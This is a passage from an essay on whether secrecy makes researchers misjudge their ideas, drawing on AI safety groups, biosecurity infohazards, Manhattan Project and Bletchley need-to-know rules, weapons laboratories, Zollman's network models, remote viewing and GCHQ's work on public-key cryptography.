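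Authors responded for only about a quarter of the possible author-paper pairs, and acceptance isn't the same as merit, but the result is still a useful baseline. These authors overestimated their chances of acceptance nearly threefold with no secrecy involved, so a secretive researcher who overrates her idea threefold may be no worse than her colleagues. To blame secrecy, we would need to show that people with secret ideas overrate them more, or for longer, than people with public ideas do, and Millidge's anecdotes don't compare the two groups.

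Criticism also does not reliably humble the people who receive it. After reading their reviews, at least 30% of respondents had a higher opinion of their own paper than before, for both rejected and accepted papers. Some of them may have had good reason, because reviewers are inconsistent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes an experiment at the same conference in which two separate committees reviewed 882 papers. Wen and colleagues report 75.8% agreement on decisions at that conference. Committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would agree about 65% of the time.

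Publishing also rewards exaggeration. A paper that promises a breakthrough attracts more readers than one that promises a small gain, and its author gets that attention well before anyone checks the claim. But anyone who doubts a published method can run it and judge for themselves, so the field can reject an exaggerated claim even if the author never does. A field can't correct a secret idea this way, because the holder may be the only person with an opinion of it.

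Millidge's own point about failed projects limits this advantage. If researchers seldom publish negative results, much of the correction in open science happens informally, and a secretive researcher would miss it even if she read every paper in her area.

### Private review

A researcher can keep an idea secret and still show it to a few people she trusts, who may correct it. Millidge's experience is some evidence that this works. When people eventually told him their supposedly hazardous ideas, he was well-read enough to discover on his own that the ideas were old.

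He still doubts that a group of trusted insiders could do the job for a whole field. He expects it to get more requests than it can handle, and to lack most of the people whose insights the field will need. Einstein was a patent clerk when he did his early work, and could hardly have done it if physicists had shared their research only among professors at a few elite universities. Several commenters replied by citing Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory (the mathematical study of how much information a channel can carry). They thought he developed nearly all of it himself and that nobody else was close. Another replied that Shannon was among the first to face the problem and that somebody else would soon have solved it.

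That dispute is about who makes discoveries. Reviewing is easier, because recognising that an idea is old or that it failed on large models takes knowledge of the field but not genius. The objection about overload also applies to reviewers, but the one about Einstein mostly doesn't.

The choice of reviewers matters more. Choosing confidants for their discretion, as Leake does, tends to select friends with similar views, though it is hard to say how similar. In the NeurIPS survey, Rastogi and colleagues found that co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, roughly as often as authors' rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions. So even close collaborators judge somewhat independently, at least when comparing two papers they both know well.

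Reviewers also need to be asked whether the work is correct, not only whether to publish it. Conjecture planned to ask alignment researchers outside the company whether it should publish each piece of work. A reviewer could sensibly answer "no" without knowing whether the work was correct, and the staff might then take the answer as a compliment. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, two anonymous critics complained that outsiders could hardly evaluate the company's newer research programme, which aimed to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps, because Conjecture was withholding the details as hazardous. The critics thought poorly of the company's research, but they did not ask it to publish everything. They suggested that it show any truly hazardous details to a small pool of trusted researchers for evaluation.

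Every reviewer is another person who could leak the idea. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* takes this worry to an extreme, arguing that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everyone knows it, and that sharing one among a few people is just a "power play". But the post concedes that a secret can last a long time without lasting forever, and someone with a capability idea may want only a few years' delay. A commenter on the post argued, more usefully, that one person alone can't tell whether the world could defend itself against a dangerous idea, so she should usually take it to people who might be able to prepare for it.

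A researcher who trusts nobody could ask a language model to evaluate an idea without telling anyone else about it. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a single good graphics card, to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without the special training. If a model could judge whether an idea was important with the same accuracy, a positive judgment would raise the 7.5% in the example to about 21%.

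But that is a big assumption, because the model compared published methods on existing benchmarks, and an important secret idea may have no obvious rival and no suitable benchmark. Wen and colleagues came closer to the secret case when they tested their own system on 35 unpublished ideas. Its accuracy was 63.6%, down from 77% on their main test, which would raise the 7.5% only to about 12%. Models trained on published results also can't learn from failures that nobody wrote up. They may be most useful for the literature search that Millidge's acquaintances skipped, which requires no forecasting.

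### Complaints from biosecurity

People who work on preventing engineered pandemics have made similar complaints. One critic in the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on such risks, wrote that even senior specialists disagree about what counts as an infohazard. Newcomers therefore struggle to learn what they may discuss, and senior specialists can't always correct them without revealing something hazardous. Staff at one large funder, Open Philanthropy, hold much of the authority. They are especially cautious and have little time to explain their reasoning, so junior people end up deferring to their conclusions without hearing the reasons.

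A biosecurity researcher who commented on a draft described a "gospel" of approved interventions that takes up most of junior people's attention. Newcomers ask one another whether they will work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light, as though the field had no other projects. The people who overrate this short list of solutions may know no secrets at all. These onlookers assume that somebody more senior has seen the full argument.

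Stockpiling protective equipment shows why the missing argument matters. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, not including storage, and would last only about five years. That may be worth the money if a sufficiently severe pandemic is likely enough and the respirators would stop it. To show this, advocates would have to explain in detail how such a pandemic might happen, which they hesitate to do. According to one of the critic's contacts, a professor sympathetic to the movement couldn't understand how its biosecurity specialists expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss its nature. The critic's mentor says that giving policy advice without reasons has made others in the field suspicious and has begun to cause a backlash.

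People can also treat criticism as an infohazard. *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* began as an answer to someone who asked whether LessWrong should delete a post criticising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's response to the coronavirus. The worry was that such criticism could do harm during a crisis, but deleting the post would have removed a chance to find out whether the agency was wrong. In the surrounding debate, one participant said that biosecurity specialists and effective altruists agreed that people take infohazards too lightly. Another strongly disagreed and wished that people would talk about infohazards less.

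Like Millidge, the biosecurity critic relies on conversations and gives no counts. A grantmaker who replied welcomed the post but thought infohazards were only one of several reasons the field is opaque. Writing up decisions takes time, and candour can upset donors or look bad in public. The grantmaker expected these obstacles to be easier to remove, and suggested starting with subjects that carry little hazard, such as how best to maintain the norm against biological weapons.

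## How need-to-know rules cut a group off from outsiders

Biosecurity specialists mostly decide for themselves whom to tell about a dangerous idea, but governments have formal systems for this. In the United States, a security clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. To see a particular secret, she must also satisfy a need-to-know rule. Under the federal definition in *need-to-know*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, an official must determine that she needs that specific information to perform or assist in an authorised government task.

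Officials who apply need-to-know rules strictly can end up not telling staff what their job is. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein recalls in Inference that he arrived at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the summer of 1957 with the clearance its technical divisions required. He shared an office with another young physicist, and after a couple of days they realised that nobody was telling them anything, including what they were supposed to do.

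Need-to-know rules keep secrets both from outsiders and from colleagues in other parts of the group, so neither can criticise the work. An organisation can also keep secrets from outsiders without keeping them from its own members. In a small company, for example, all the staff may know the plans for the next product and tell nobody else.

In the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue badges and learned only what their jobs required, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Leading scientists wore white badges, which at Los Alamos admitted them to lectures about the project's progress and main problems. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted information compartmentalized throughout it. But Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory,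 insisted on weekly scientific meetings because he thought his staff couldn't solve hard problems without them.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, who had studied the Vietnam War for the Pentagon and the RAND research institute, warned Henry Kissinger about the effects of holding special clearances above top secret. Kissinger had long dealt with top-secret material as a consultant, but he was about to enter government and would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty of these higher clearances. Ellsberg had held several himself. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) and TaoSecurity's *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets* (2015) both reprint his account of the warning from his memoir, *Secrets*.

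Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would at first be exhilarated by so much secret information, then feel like a fool for having written and talked about the same subjects for years without it. After about two weeks he would get used to having it and start to think everybody else was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn how much the secret material left out and how often it was wrong.

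Ellsberg thought that people with clearances would find it very hard to learn from anyone without them. Whenever an outsider gave them advice, they would have to ask themselves what the outsider would say with the same information. He thought this was so taxing that people give up and stop listening. Because they also have to hide what they know, they think about what they want the outsider to believe instead of whether the outsider is right.

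Ellsberg's warning goes beyond the secrecy heuristic. A person can read secret reports with perfect scepticism and still lose touch with outside experts, because interpreting their advice takes so much work. Some discounting of their advice is justified. If a secret fact would change an expert's advice one time in five, a listener who knows the fact should trust her advice somewhat less. But if he stops listening, he also loses her advice the other four times, when the fact would not have changed it.

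Ellsberg's account is one man's memory of a conversation decades before his memoir, though he said he had seen the pattern in his superiors and colleagues as well as in himself. His case was also unusual. Outside the Beltway's *Daniel Ellsberg Wants More Leaks* points out that most people with clearances see very little secret information and that almost none see the kind he saw. The mental exercise he described is tiring when secrets bear on nearly every conversation. A researcher whose only secret is a training trick could listen to outsiders on most subjects without that effort. She might still ignore them on how soon powerful AI will arrive if she believes her trick changes the answer.

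### Weapons scientists behind the boundary

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied a whole community that lived with this kind of secrecy. He had been an anti-nuclear activist, and a public debate with a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California impressed him so much that he moved there in 1987 to do fieldwork (MIT News, *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*). He spent two and a half years on it (MIT Technology Review, *Inside the Bomb Factory*, 1997). Because of the secrecy, he couldn't join the scientists at work and had to rely on interviews (Yee, 1998, *Nuclear Rites*, a review of Gusterson's book of the same name).

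Gusterson found that the laboratory applied its secrecy rules unevenly and that scientists interpreted them differently. Even so, he concluded that the culture of secrecy tended to make the scientists "a privileged but somewhat isolated elite" and gave them a sense of group loyalty. They couldn't discuss their frustrations at work in any detail with their families. If they wanted to leave, they might not be able to show another employer what they had done.

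For a 1990 book, Debra Rosenthal interviewed scientists at two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, reprints passages from the book alongside Gusterson's conclusion. Many of the scientists told Rosenthal that classified work had cut them off from mainstream science. Some said that academic scientists refused to send them drafts of new papers. A young weapons designer complained that nobody reviewed his group's work, so people could do very bad work without anyone knowing. He thought his colleagues believed that the physics of 1955 was still state of the art.

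That designer was unhappy and hoped to leave, and the Study Group had reasons to choose unflattering passages. But his account is specific, and it describes the same error Millidge found among secretive AI researchers, who mistook old ideas for new ones.

A group cut off by secrecy can still criticize its own work if it has enough experts. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how the American national laboratories built a classified community with its own conferences, publications and committees. Colleagues at Los Alamos could therefore review a Livermore designer's work. Such reviewers may share much of the designer's training and many of his assumptions, and secret review doesn't always prevent exaggeration, as the 1980s dispute over Livermore's X-ray laser showed.

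Weapons designers also got feedback that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, reports Gusterson's view that designers learned how they were doing from nuclear tests. If a bomb fizzled in the Nevada desert, everyone at the laboratory would know, however highly its designer thought of it.

The laboratories argued in the 1980s that they couldn't be sure old weapons still worked without nuclear tests. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, was the only person at the laboratory who disagreed publicly. In May 1993, according to Gusterson's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* (Institute for Advanced Study), Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary invited the laboratories' directors to Washington to make the case for more tests. She also invited Kidder and two outside physicists, Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel, to argue against them.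 Officials got von Hippel a security clearance in one day so that he could attend. Gusterson interviewed ten people who were there. Their accounts differ in places, but they all agree that the meeting went badly for the directors. One director finally said that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received as much money as before.

The meeting is encouraging for people who want secrecy without insularity, because it exposed the laboratories' argument to informed opponents without revealing secrets to the public. But a cabinet secretary had to arrange it, and the directors had a strong interest in the answer because tests were Livermore's main product. The directors may also have been partly right in the 1980s, before they had the lasers and supercomputers bought with later budgets.

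When Gusterson visited Livermore after testing had ended, designers told him they had great confidence in the weapons, based on experiments, computer simulations and their agreement with one another. He was less sure. A retired designer had told him that an inexperienced designer with a simulation program is like a drunk driver convinced of his own excellent judgement. According to a 2012 government report, shots at the laboratory's giant laser were producing less energy than simulations had predicted. The laser's former director had expected it to reach ignition, meaning that the fuel releases more energy than the laser puts in, by the end of 2012, but it did not do so until December 2022. This does not mean the bombs would fail, but designers who agree because they use the same simulations will also share the simulations' errors.

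### Walls between colleagues

Strict secrecy rules separated Britain's wartime codebreakers from each other as well as from outsiders. *Secrecy at Work*, by the organisation researchers Costas and Grey, draws on Grey's study of Bletchley Park, where the codebreakers read German military messages during the Second World War. That study used mainly archives, with a few interviews. *Secrecy at Work* also draws on interviews and observation at accounting and consulting firms between 1992 and 2009.

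Bletchley Park's codebreaking organisation grew from about 200 people to almost 10,000. Managers told everyone on arrival, and repeatedly afterwards, to say nothing about their work to family or friends. Staff couldn't discuss it with colleagues outside their team, or even with teammates outside their working area. They also learned not to ask what others did. Most never knew what their work was really for, and some didn't know they worked for a codebreaking organisation.

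Costas and Grey argue that organisations keep things secret because they are valuable, but that secrecy also makes things seem valuable. They add that an organisation with an ingrained habit of secrecy hides more than it needs to. Critics say the same about AI safety groups in particular. But neither the Bletchley study nor the research on firms set out to examine secrecy. Costas and Grey use them as illustrations, and don't compare how highly people rated the same information when it was secret and when it was public.

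Bletchley Park shows that a group can keep strict secrecy and still judge its results well. A codebreaker could see for herself whether a key turned the message into readable German, so she didn't need a colleague from another building to check it.

Need-to-know rules do more damage when an outsider knows about a problem that the people affected can't see for themselves. Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist on the Manhattan Project, gives a frightening example in *Los Alamos From Below*. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was separating the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary kind. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much of the explosive form a sample contained, but the Oak Ridge staff never got it right. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on going to see why. The Army objected because its policy was to keep all information about the bomb in one place.

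Segrè went to Oak Ridge anyway, saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution, and asked whether they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they did. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had assumed that a smaller amount was safe. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, which makes them far more effective. In water, a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb could start a reaction and kill people nearby. The Oak Ridge staff didn't know about this danger, and the Los Alamos physicists who knew about slow neutrons didn't know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium.

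When Feynman inspected the plant, he found another problem, which Segrè had missed. Segrè had noticed many boxes of uranium in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff a list of safety rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people can't follow rules like these unless they understand the reasons for them, and the colonel gave way.

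In his lecture, Feynman also described the people who did calculations for the bomb at Los Alamos. The Army had recruited bright young men with engineering ability, put them in front of IBM punched-card machines and told them nothing about what the numbers were for. When Feynman took over the group, he got permission to tell them the purpose of the work. They then worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. They solved nine problems in the next three months, after solving three in the previous nine months.

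That is nine times as fast, which Shortform's *Richard Feynman, The Manhattan Project, and a New World* rounds up to ten. The Los Alamos National Laboratory says Feynman cut each calculation from three months to less than three weeks, a factor of between four and five. The two figures are compatible because one of the group's new methods was to run several problems through the machines at the same time. If each problem took three weeks and two ran at once, the group would finish almost nine in three months.

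It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from telling the group the secret. The group got a new manager at the same time, and may have been getting better with practice anyway. The explanation could also have worked in two ways, by making the staff care more and by letting them see which steps they could rearrange. The story is awkward for the critics' claim because secrecy had hidden the importance of the work from the men doing it. They were working on one of the most important projects of the war, but had no reason to think their sums mattered. They rightly thought more highly of their work once Feynman had told them what it was for.

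Need-to-know rules between teams can lead staff to underrate or overrate the work around them. A staff member who does not know the purpose of her own project may underrate it. If she knows that the team next door has a secret but not what it is, she may overrate that team's work, because she is in the same position as an outsider.

The Army also had a good reason for its need-to-know rules. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for technical reports, security concerns at Los Alamos turned out to be justified, because two scientists there were spying for the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, worked in the theoretical division, where the physicists discussed their problems most freely. Hans Bethe, who led that division, used to try out his ideas on Feynman, who would tell him he was crazy. Stricter rules would have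 given Fuchs less to pass on, but they would also have made such arguments harder to have.

### When isolation helps

Some philosophers of science argue that researchers can talk to one another too much. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman simulated groups of researchers who choose between two methods. They know how often the old method works, but not whether the new one is better. Each researcher starts with her own opinion of the new method. In each round she uses whichever method she thinks is better, sees her own results and those of the researchers she is connected to, and updates her opinion by Bayes' rule. Trials of the old method provide no evidence about the new one, so if everyone gives up on the new method, they never find out whether they were wrong.

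A small example with easier numbers than Zollman's shows how this can happen. The old method works 50% of the time. Four researchers know that the new method works either 60% or 40% of the time, and in fact it is 60%. Each starts out 60% confident that the new method is the better one, so each tries it ten times. After a researcher has seen *s* successes and *f* failures,

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{s-f}$$

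Suppose Ana gets 3 successes, Ben 5, Cleo 6 and Dan 5. That makes 19 successes in 40 trials, an unlucky result for a method that works 60% of the time. If all four share their results, they all become less than 50% confident and return to the old method for good. If instead they sit in a ring, in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan, and each sees only their own results and those of their two neighbours, Cleo never sees Ana's bad results.

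| Researcher | Successes in ten trials | Confidence if everyone shares | Confidence in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 40% | 23% |
| Ben | 5 | 40% | 40% |
| Cleo | 6 | 40% | 77% |
| Dan | 5 | 40% | 40% |

In the ring, Cleo keeps testing the new method. If she gets another 6 successes in the next round, Ben and Dan see the results, return to 60% confidence and start testing it again. The chance that all four give up after the first round is about 7.4% if everyone shares and about 1.9% in the ring. The ring is slower when things go well, because each researcher sees 30 trials a round instead of 40. With average luck, the four would pass 99.99% confidence after three rounds if everyone shared and after four in the ring.

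Zollman's simulations showed the same trade-off. Sparsely connected groups settled on the better method more often than densely connected ones, but took longer. His paper *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives stomach ulcers as a real example. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria cause ulcers, but in 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren finally showed in the 1980s that bacteria were responsible. The field might have discovered this earlier if a few researchers had never heard of the 1954 study.

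Sparse connections can help a group by keeping different opinions alive for a while, but the benefit disappears if the disagreement never ends. Zollman found that extreme starting opinions can also keep a group from giving up on an idea too soon, because stubborn researchers need more bad results before they change their minds. When he combined the two, however, disagreement could keep the group from agreeing on the truth indefinitely. This suggests that a group that is both isolated and very sure of itself may have the same problem.

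Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how far the result extends by varying the number of researchers, the difference between the methods and the number of trials in each round (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Sparse networks did better only in a narrow range of hard problems, with few researchers, small differences and little data. Zollman's simulations had used a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point, so small that a batch of 1,000 trials would make the better method look worse about 46% of the time. On easier problems, sharing everything was about as reliable, and it was faster. If each of the four researchers in the example ran 100 trials a round instead of ten, the chance that they would all give up after sharing their first results would fall from 7.4% to less than one in 10,000, so a ring could hardly improve on full sharing.

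A group that shares everything inside and nothing outside doesn't get Zollman's benefit, even on problems in the narrow range where limited sharing can help. Defenders of secretive AI safety groups could fairly argue that their problems are in that range, since few people work on the theory of how to control superintelligent AI and they get little data. But the members of such a group all see the same results, so they change their minds together, like the four researchers who share everything. Secrecy also stops outsiders from doing for the group what Cleo does for Ben and Dan.

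Suppose twelve researchers work on the new method in three sealed teams of four. Each team has a 7.4% chance of giving up after the first round, so the chance that at least one does is about 21%. That team will never learn of its mistake, even if the other two prove that the method works. If all twelve share everything, the chance that they all give up is only about 1%, because 120 trials are less likely to mislead them than 40. The sealed teams' one advantage is that they almost never all give up at once, but this helps the field only if a successful team eventually publishes. Restricting what members of each team share with one another, as MIRI did for some of its research, would restore some diversity within a team but leave it just as cut off from the others.

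Zollman's model also addresses a different error from the one that worries the critics. His researchers can go permanently wrong only by abandoning a good method. Those who believe in a bad method keep testing it, so they soon find out that it's bad. If the new method in the example really worked 40% of the time, four researchers who shared their results would have about a 13% chance of still preferring it after one round and less than a 5% chance after two. The model doesn't include a researcher who believes in her idea but won't test it because she thinks the test would be dangerous.

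### How often explorers should publish

A similar disagreement arose in 2022, when Jeff Kaufman, who writes about effective altruism, argued that Leverage Research had become too inward-looking to tell whether its discoveries were new or valuable. He thought research groups should write publicly about their work to avoid this. A commenter replied that Kaufman was trying to tie unusual researchers too closely to the mainstream. The commenter argued that everyone benefits from a major discovery no matter who makes it, so a field should care more about whether one group succeeds than about how many go wrong.

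The commenter also thought that having to publish often would change which ideas people look for. Researchers would choose projects that soon produce something presentable. They would also try to persuade the community when they should be trying to satisfy themselves, which is harder than persuading others if they are better than their audience. The commenter compared them to a child at the piano who looks at a parent after every key and so never learns to listen. The commenter believed that frequent publication would make their own work less effective, and put the chance that this was a delusion at about 10%. They had quoted from a paper on network models like Zollman's, but said that such simulations are extremely weak evidence about what real researchers should do.

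Kaufman answered that he had nothing against risky research. He argued that a group that believes it has succeeded can either act on its results or explain them to others. If it acts without outside checks, there is a good chance it has got something wrong. If it explains them, it has to do the work of communicating anyway, so it gains little by putting that work off. He added that explaining an idea to people who don't share your background shows you which parts you don't understand yet.

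He also agreed that nobody should have to check in with the whole community at every step. For a typical researcher in a field with poor natural feedback, he suggested talking to close colleagues every week, more distant colleagues every quarter, and the wider world once a year. He thought Leverage's researchers had talked plenty with close colleagues but too little with the wider world. The commenter roughly agreed, but wanted to separate feedback that improves research from work done to make it look respectable to funders.

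That schedule answers much of the commenter's objection, since a year is long enough to pursue a strange idea without interruption. It doesn't help someone who thinks her results are too dangerous to publish, though she could still follow the weekly and quarterly parts with people she trusts. The commenter's argument about discoveries also assumes that a misguided group wastes only its own time. A group that wrongly believes it has found a shortcut to superhuman AI may do more damage, for instance by giving funders or policymakers bad advice about how long they have.

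Another commenter asked why Kaufman emphasised publication when the Manhattan Project had got good feedback without it. Someone who had worked at Leverage similarly said that many early researchers in electricity learned directly from their experiments and shared little until they had a finished theory or a new instrument. Kaufman agreed that feedback was what mattered and that publication was one way to get it. He said the Manhattan Project's scientists were building physical things, which makes it much harder to be wrong about whether you are making progress. They had also brought a remarkably large share of the world's experts into the project.

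## What classified research programmes show

Even people who build physical things can disagree for years about whether they are making progress. In the 1980s the Livermore laboratory was developing an X-ray laser, a weapon meant to destroy Soviet missiles with beams powered by a nuclear explosion. Livermore's scientists tested the idea with underground nuclear explosions but still disagreed about how powerful the beams were and how soon they could have a weapon.

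### The X-ray laser

Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped found Livermore, promoted the laser to senior officials as part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend the United States against missiles. In December 1983 he wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three factors measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's nuclear design work, thought this was premature. He drafted a letter to Keyworth replacing "quantitative" with "qualitative", which at Livermore meant a looser match, and saying that many physics questions remained. This account comes from *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

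Woodruff never sent the letter, because Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel thought that Keyworth, a physicist who had already heard briefings on the laser, would know that Teller was a "technical optimist" and read him with that in mind.

A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. Super-Excalibur was mostly theoretical at the time, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another correction. He wrote that at current funding Livermore wouldn't reach even the brightness planned for the original version before the end of the century. He called a weapon like the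 one Teller described "not impossible, but very unlikely."

Batzel preferred that Woodruff not send this letter either, because it asked Nitze for money outside the normal budget process. Woodruff instead briefed Nitze in person for about two hours and left nothing in writing. He never got to put his case to McFarlane or to CIA director William Casey, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed in April 1985.

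Some of Wood's figures came from test results that turned out to be wrong. The laser's pulse was so intense that it affected the instrument measuring it, and Livermore scientists began to question the power they had calculated. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reports that the laboratory presented its results to SDI officials in June 1985 and revised results at another briefing in July. GAO also interviewed the people who had raised technical problems, whom a newspaper had portrayed as critics of the programme. They were participants or peer reviewers who generally supported it, and none doubted that the device had produced laser light.

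So colleagues with clearances corrected the measurements about three months after Wood's briefing, without help from the public. The argument about what the laser could become lasted much longer. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. In February 1986 a congressional committee asked Batzel whether any data supported the desk-sized weapon, and he said none did. Woodruff filed a grievance in 1987, and a group opposed to SDI released details of the affair later that year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*, Woodruff said the laboratory had forced him out and reduced him to entry-level status.

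The 1988 GAO review makes it harder to see this dispute as one honest man standing up to an enthusiast. It found that Livermore's official statements, including some of Woodruff's, resembled most of the ones he objected to. Three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, for example, Woodruff himself wrote that two of the three factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Livermore scientists who knew the programme disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate.

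But GAO compared Teller's statements with the laboratory's official ones and didn't try to determine whether the official ones were correct. It could show that Teller was about as optimistic as the rest of Livermore, but not whether the whole laboratory was too optimistic about the weapon, which it never built. *National Lab Briefs* (1989), in The Scientist, reports that a congressman called the review inaccurate, misleading and biased and asked for a retraction, which GAO refused.

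If the work had been public, Woodruff could have published his objections, and physicists elsewhere could have calculated whether the desk-sized weapon was plausible. Secrecy also makes it harder to judge Teller now. In the public version of the 1988 review, phrases such as "in the foreseeable future" replace the dates he gave, so a reader can't work out how wrong he was. But secrecy probably didn't cause Teller's optimism, which his colleagues already knew about, and a manager can stop an employee from sending an awkward letter without a secrecy rule.

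### Remote viewing

From the early 1970s, American intelligence agencies also paid for research on remote viewing, the supposed psychic ability to describe places one has never visited. The CIA ran a programme from 1972 to 1977, and the Defense Intelligence Agency later ran one that became known as Star Gate. Most of the research took place at two contractors, first SRI International in California and then SAIC.

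In *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, the statistician Jessica Utts (1995) retells a 1975 account by the scientists who ran the psychic research. They wrote that it might never have received support without three apparent successes. In one, a viewer who had only a set of coordinates described a secret underground facility in West Virginia. He apparently named code words and staff accurately enough to set off a security investigation. The sponsoring agency's own people confirmed that the description was substantially correct, but outsiders couldn't check it because the facility was secret.

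The later laboratory experiments were more careful. A viewer tried to describe a photograph that the experimenters had chosen at random. A judge who didn't know which photograph it was then ranked five photographs by how well they matched the description. If the viewer had no psychic ability, the right photograph would get an average rank of 3. The researchers measured success by

$$\text{effect size}=\frac{3-\text{average rank}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

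where √2 is the standard deviation of a rank picked at random from 1 to 5. Utts put the effect between 0.2 and 0.5, which corresponds to an average rank between about 2.7 and 2.3.

In 1988 a National Research Council panel found little or no support for remote viewing, but it had seen only unclassified research up to 1986, and the programme continued. The next outside review came about because Congress wanted the CIA to take over the programme. In 1995 the CIA declassified its earlier work and hired the American Institutes for Research, a private research organisation, to review the whole effort, which it did in *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995). The reviewers included Utts, who had written favourably about psychic research, and Ray Hyman, a sceptical psychologist.

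Utts and Hyman both thought that the SAIC experiments were much better than the early ones and that their results were too strong to be due to chance. Utts concluded that psychic functioning was "well established" and that further experiments to prove it would be of little use. Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, couldn't name a flaw that explained the results but thought it far too early to rule one out. The same viewers and photographs appeared in experiment after experiment. In experiments where viewers described a target freely, the project's leader, Edwin May, had apparently done all the judging himself, because he knew how each viewer tended to express things. Both reviewers wanted independent judges to redo it.

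Hyman blamed much of this on secrecy, which had kept other scientists from criticising the experiments early on and other laboratories from repeating them. By his count, more than twenty years of research had produced only ten adequate experiments, all from one laboratory. He also blamed the sponsors for asking the researchers to investigate too many questions with too little money. The programme had a distinguished oversight committee, but he thought this fell far short of open criticism.

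Parapsychologists had published a series of telepathy experiments that they thought ruled out any ordinary explanation. When Hyman, who had not taken part, obtained much of the raw data, he found that people had scored above chance only on pictures or video clips that had already served as targets in the experiment. This suggests a fault in the procedure but doesn't prove one. Daryl Bem, one of the investigators, thought it was another peculiarity of psychic ability. Nobody outside the secret programme could have checked its data in this way until 1995.

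Hyman's history of parapsychology also weakens the case against secrecy. For over a century, researchers who published openly were sure they had proof of psychic powers, and each generation dropped the previous generation's proof as defective. Open publication let critics and other parapsychologists find the defects, which is why most scientists never accepted the results, but it didn't make believers any less confident.

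The agencies could also have tested remote viewing without publishing anything. Hyman suggested secretly giving evaluators a false target half the time, with the viewer also unaware, to see whether the evaluators would still be as impressed by the description. This had happened by accident in earlier experiments, when a professor acting as judge marvelled at how well the descriptions fitted the places, then learned that he had matched them to the wrong ones.

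The people who used remote viewing reports for intelligence work seem to have been less impressed than those who funded the programme. They told the American Institutes for Research that viewers got some broad background right but never gave the concrete details the users needed. No agency had ever used the information to guide an operation. The institutes advised against continuing the programme, and it ended in 1995. Secrecy may have protected it from scientists who would have attacked it, but evidently didn't convince the people who received the reports that they were valuable.

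### Public-key cryptography

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency that grew out of Bletchley Park, made the opposite mistake. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to distribute the secret keys they needed for encrypted messages. Everyone assumed that a sender and a receiver had to share a secret before they could communicate safely. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that he thought so too until he read a wartime telephone company report. The report proposed that the receiver add noise to the line while the sender spoke and then subtract it. Only the receiver would know what the noise was, so the sender wouldn't need to know any secret.

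James Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and one night in bed he proved that they could. In his scheme, the receiver picks a secret number, uses it to look up a second number in a huge table, and sends the second number openly. The sender scrambles the message using that number and another table, and the receiver unscrambles it using the secret number and a third table. Even an enemy who has all three tables can't work backwards to the secret number if the tables are large and random enough. Ellis wrote up the proof in 1970, but nobody at GCHQ could turn it into a practical method for more than three years.

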